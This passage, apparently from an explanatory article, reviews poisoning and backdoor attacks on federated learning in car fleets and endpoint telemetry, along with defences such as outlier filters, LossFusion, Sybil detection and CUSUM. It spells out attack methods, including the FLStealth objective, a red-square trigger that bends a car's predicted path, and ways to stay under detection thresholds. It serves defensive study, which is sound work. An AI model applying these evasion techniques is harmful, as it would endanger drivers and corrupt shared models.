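Marchal and colleagues tried replacing the sum with a median over the computers that report a given pair. With one malicious computer inflating the count, all five target launches stayed in category 5. With five malicious computers, the median protected only one of the five targets, and with ten it protected none. Ten computers are 0.3 per cent of the fleet, but at most five honest computers had reported each target, so the attackers outnumbered them. A median is much weaker when most clients have nothing to report than when every client sends a value for every parameter, as in the image experiments described earlier.

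### Discarding suspect models before the sum

Marchal and colleagues had more success with a filter that removes suspicious local models before the server adds them up. Inflating a rare launch and flooding the server with other rare launches both require a computer to report many launches that the global model ranks as rare. The filter therefore describes each local model by 18 numbers. For each category from 2 to 10, it calculates the share of the computer's launches in that category and the share from the category's most frequent pair. In one test, a single pair in category 6 made up 1 to 10 per cent of the launches in poisoned models, compared with about 0.001 per cent in honest ones.

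To decide which models are unusual, the filter uses an elliptic envelope, a standard method that assumes honest examples follow a bell-shaped distribution and draws an ellipse around most of them. The distance of a model x from the centre μ is given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where the table Σ records how much the 18 numbers vary and how they vary together. The server discards any model beyond a certain distance. The operator sets that distance by choosing what share of the training examples should fall outside the ellipse.

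With this share at 5 per cent, the filter caught all 1,000 poisoned models in each of five tests with inflated counts. When the attackers spread the false launches over 5 to 50 computers, it missed one of 425 poisoned models. AUROR, an older method that sorts clients into two clusters, missed more than half of the poisoned models in several of these tests.

The 5 per cent setting also flagged 6.1 per cent of honest models from another week, which would mean discarding over 2,400 a day in a fleet of 40,000 computers. Lowering the setting to 0.1 per cent cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. The filter still caught every model that flooded the server with rare launches, but Marchal and colleagues did not repeat the main test with inflated counts at this setting. In a smaller comparison of nine attacks, it caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned models. An attacker who can choose which computer to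 use would look for one like those that produced the 23 missed models. Marchal and colleagues say that only a 100 per cent detection rate stops such an attacker.

They also designed the 18 numbers after studying the attacks they tested. An attacker who knew the filter could spread the false Teams launches over 1,000 computers, with fewer than 15 on each, but would have to infect that many machines or buy licences for them.

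The filter reads each computer's counts, so it doesn't work under ordinary secure aggregation. Clients could in principle use EIFFeL to prove that hidden counts satisfy the same conditions, but based on measurements with 100 clients, a list of 100,000 program pairs would require about 1.3 GB of traffic per computer.

From July to October 2020, Marchal and colleagues ran the filter at the 0.1 per cent setting on an experimental system that received over 40,000 local models a day. The filter discarded 20 to 80 models a day, and the rate did not rise even though nobody retrained it. The team expected no attacks during this time. If there were none, all of the roughly 3,700 alarms were false.

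### A red square that turns the car

Poisoned training data can affect where a car goes. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a car's path from a camera image, as 17 points ahead of the car. They used about 80,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries, and divided the training images at random among 40 simulated cars, four of which were malicious. The server selected ten cars in each of 30 rounds, so about 70 per cent of rounds included at least one malicious car.

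Their attack FLStealth aims to ruin the model without standing out. A malicious car first trains an honest model, then trains a second one to minimise

−κ × (prediction error) + (mean squared difference from the honest model)

The minus sign rewards bad predictions, and the other term keeps the poisoned model close to the honest one. A smaller κ makes the attack weaker but harder to detect. The table shows the average prediction error over the last ten rounds. In the label attack, the malicious cars multiplied the true paths by −100:

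| Defence | No attack | False labels | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 7.92 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 484 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

Outlier tests such as Krum compare updates with one another, and the FLStealth attack is designed to pass that comparison. Loss Defence tests each car's model on the server's own images and removes the four worst. It failed against a different attack, which shuffles parameters and raised the error to 4.44. LossFusion also takes into account how removing a car changes the combined model, and it kept the error near 3 against every untargeted attack. Both defences were given the number of malicious cars, and both need to run each car's model separately.

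A server would detect an error of 342 billion, but a backdoor is harder to detect because the model otherwise drives normally. Garg and colleagues had the malicious cars add a red square to 30 per cent of their images and bend the last five points of the path to the right. The backdoor got past all six defences they tried. In a demonstration with LossFusion in place, a person by the road held up a screen showing the red pattern, and the model predicted a right turn although the road went the other way.

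The measured effect looks small. With LossFusion, the average error was 3.08 on ordinary images and 3.28 on images with the square. Multi-Krum had the smallest gap between the two, at 0.06, but its predictions still turned when the square appeared. An average over 17 points can evidently hide a dangerous change in the last five. Garg and colleagues give no figures for how much the square affects a clean model's error, so part of each gap may come from the square covering something important in the image.

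### Intrusion detectors trained by cars

Several recent studies examine models that detect attacks on cars. The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in authentication, so an intruder who gets onto it can impersonate the brake or engine control unit. Cars can jointly train a model to recognise forged messages, and poisoning that model would help the intruder stay hidden.

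In *Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan (2026) compared six aggregation rules on 4.6 million CAN messages. They simulated ten cars, usually with four malicious. Without an attack, all six rules reached F1 scores between 0.906 and 0.911. When the malicious cars swapped the labels for harmless and hostile messages, plain averaging fell to 0.693, while Multi-Krum scored 0.887 and the geometric median 0.880. When the malicious cars enlarged their updates fivefold, the geometric median scored 0.913 and the ordinary median 0.911.

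The ranking changed completely when the attack was a backdoor. Plain averaging and both medians still had high F1 scores, but they let over 95 per cent of messages with the trigger pass as harmless. Multi-Krum let through only 4 per cent. It failed in the driving experiment, but may have done better here because the detector has fewer than 1,000 parameters, which makes a backdoor harder to conceal. Every rule was fast enough, taking at most 4 milliseconds to combine the ten models.

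The trimmed mean did badly because it removed too few values. With a trimming fraction of 0.1, it removes only the highest and lowest of the ten values for each parameter. At least two of the four attackers' values therefore remain, and three remain if they all lie at one end. Raising the fraction to 0.3 improved the F1 score against enlarged updates from 0.655 to 0.831, but an operator has to guess the number of attackers to choose this setting.

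Lam, Cho and colleagues report that detectors trained on data from real vehicles stay accurate as long as most clients are honest (*Robust Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Autonomous Vehicles against Poisoning Attacks*, 2026). The results of Uddin and colleagues suggest that an honest majority isn't enough for some aggregation rules and attacks.

Cars can also train without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, simulated 94 vehicles learning to recognise floods of hostile radio messages. Poisoned training data planted a backdoor that made models classify a message as harmless if it gave its sender's position as (0, 0). When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10 per cent of its data let through 94 per cent of hostile messages with that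 position. When the vehicles shared models, poisoning ten of them raised the attack's average success rate to only about 20 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent took 70 poisoned vehicles.

Their defence against the backdoor removes unusual positions from each vehicle's training data. It measures how unusual a value x is by

|x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of all values from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 50, the median is 10 and the MAD is 1. The value 50 scores 27, far above the limit of 2, while 8 scores only 1.3. Unlike a standard deviation, the MAD hardly grows when someone adds an extreme value. The defence improved the detection of hostile messages by 38.8 per cent on average, although it had the advantage of knowing which measurements to check. Because each vehicle cleans its own data, nobody has to inspect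 its model, but a vehicle that is itself malicious can skip the cleaning.

These results may be too optimistic for real fleets. *SoK* (Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 60 publications on federated intrusion detection for vehicles and found that many use artificially even data, trivial benchmarks and weak attacks.

In 2020, Marchal and colleagues described knowledge of practical attacks on widely deployed machine-learning systems as "close to non-existent", and none of the vehicle studies above documents an attack on a production training pipeline. Such attacks may still have happened, since a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not publicise it. By contrast, researchers and an artist have publicly demonstrated manipulation of live traffic maps.

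### Ghost cars and a handcart

A traffic map estimates congestion from the positions and speeds of phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that Waze, a navigation app, could not reliably verify a device's location, so a program could imitate a phone in a car that didn't exist. In their experiments, a single fake client could report false congestion and accidents and make Waze reroute other drivers. An attacker who runs many fake clients can outnumber the real drivers on a road.

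Wang and colleagues propose detecting fake clients by checking which devices they have met. When two devices are physically close, they create an authenticated record of the meeting. These records form a network of devices linked by meetings. An attacker can invent any number of meetings between fake clients, but a fake client can't physically meet a stranger's phone. If the attacker also owns one real phone, a group of 1,000 fake clients may be connected to everyone else only through that phone. A search that starts from trusted devices and follows links at random will rarely reach the group, so the operator has a reason to distrust the group.

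The method did well in large simulations. In practice, new users and people who drive mostly on empty roads would also have few links. The records would reveal who has been near whom, a serious drawback in a system meant to protect privacy.

Checking that devices are real doesn't help against an attacker who has enough real devices. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* page explains that this turned the street from green to red on Google Maps, which could send drivers another way. According to Android Authority (2020), the jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but could not yet recognise wagons.

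The 99 phones could cause the jam without reporting a false position because they were mistakenly treated as 99 cars. Signed reports and records of physical meetings would not have exposed the cart, since the phones were genuine and were on that street.

### What a fleet operator can check

The handcart would have failed a test of physical plausibility. At 7 metres per car, 99 cars in a traffic jam take up almost 700 metres of a lane, but the phones were all within a metre or two of each other. A map that counted such a cluster as one vehicle would also handle a full bus correctly. A car that reports two positions 2 kilometres apart within 30 seconds would have had to drive at 240 km/h, so the position or the clock is probably wrong.

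A carmaker can prevent fake clients more directly by putting a secret key into each car's hardware. The car signs its reports with this key, which authenticates the car and lets the operator block it if it misbehaves. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest client authentication for telemetry, and Uddin and colleagues assume authenticated communication. The car can also sign masked updates, so this method is compatible with secure aggregation. But like device attestation, a signature doesn't show that a sensor measured correctly.

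Nearby vehicles can provide that evidence. If one car reports ice and 20 others that pass the same bend within a few minutes report normal grip, the first report is doubtful. The comparison works less well for rare events, because the first car to reach the ice will also disagree with the cars before it. It also fails if the attacker controls most of the cars on a quiet road, just as a few malicious computers could outvote the honest ones in reports about a rarely launched program.

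*Detecting and mitigating adversarial machine learning attacks in autonomous vehicles* proposes combining several such checks with federated learning: behaviour monitoring, a score for each vehicle and a digital twin (a software model of a physical system).

Most of these checks need reports from individual vehicles. If the operator sees only sums, it can still compare groups, such as cars of the same model in neighbouring regions, or follow one group over time.

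### Adding up small deviations

An attacker who changes the data slowly may never send a report that looks unusual by itself. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a small but lasting change. The server measures how far each new value x is above its expected level, in standard deviations, and updates a running score S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in S, and the server raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The server also runs a second score with the signs reversed to detect decreases.

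Suppose that a car reports its energy use every day and the server compares it with that of similar cars. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an invented week might look like this:

| Day | Deviation x | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Every value is less than 2 standard deviations above normal, but the score passes the limit on day 7. If honest values are independent and normally distributed, each car causes a false alarm about every 340 days, so a fleet of 100,000 cars causes about 300 a day.

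The CUSUM test also works on sums. In the earlier dilution example, one manipulated client in 100 moved the sum by 0.3 standard deviations, which a single test almost always missed. With k = 0.15 and a limit that gives one false alarm every 340 rounds, CUSUM would detect this shift after about 45 rounds on average. The server still needs the honest mean, so the test suits stable measurements such as tyre pressure better than model updates.

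An attacker who knows k can keep the shift below it, so the score keeps falling back to zero. If the operator regularly recalculates the expected level from recent reports, the attacker can also move that level gradually. Marchal and colleagues similarly note that retraining their filter every six months instead of every day gives attackers fewer chances to poison it. But an expected level that never changes will eventually cause false alarms as software, weather and driving habits change.

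### When a broken sensor looks like an attacker

A test for unusual data responds in the same way to a faulty thermometer and a forged temperature. Demir and colleagues used simulated messages with both sensor faults and deliberate attacks, because real traffic would contain both.

The three-month run at F-Secure shows how many innocent causes there can be. Marchal and colleagues examined 20 of the computers that the filter flagged repeatedly:

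| What they found | Computers |
|---|---|
| Servers running repetitive maintenance | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software that starts many programs | 4 |
| Newly installed monitoring software | 3 |
| Software installation, updates or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Authorised security tests | 2 |
| A malfunction that kept starting the same program | 1 |
| Unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 |

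Discarding some of these reports was useful even though nobody had tried to poison the model. Reports from the malfunctioning computer and the ones running malware or simulated attacks would have trained the model to treat dangerous launches as normal. Leaving out the servers can make the model raise alarms about their ordinary work, so Marchal and colleagues suggest a separate model or a list of exceptions for them.

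How a fault spreads across a fleet can help identify its cause. A worn sensor usually affects one car, while colluding attackers shift the reports from many cars in the same direction. A bad software update can also change the reports from thousands of cars overnight, but the operator can check for this by seeing whether the affected cars all run the same version. An attacker can also imitate a known fault so that the operator blames the part's manufacturer.

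An operator that only wants to keep bad data out of its model can discard suspicious reports without knowing what caused them. Before blocking a car or accusing its owner, the operator can have a workshop check the sensor against a calibrated instrument. If the sensor is accurate but the reports are still wrong, a software bug or tampering is changing the data between the sensor and the server.
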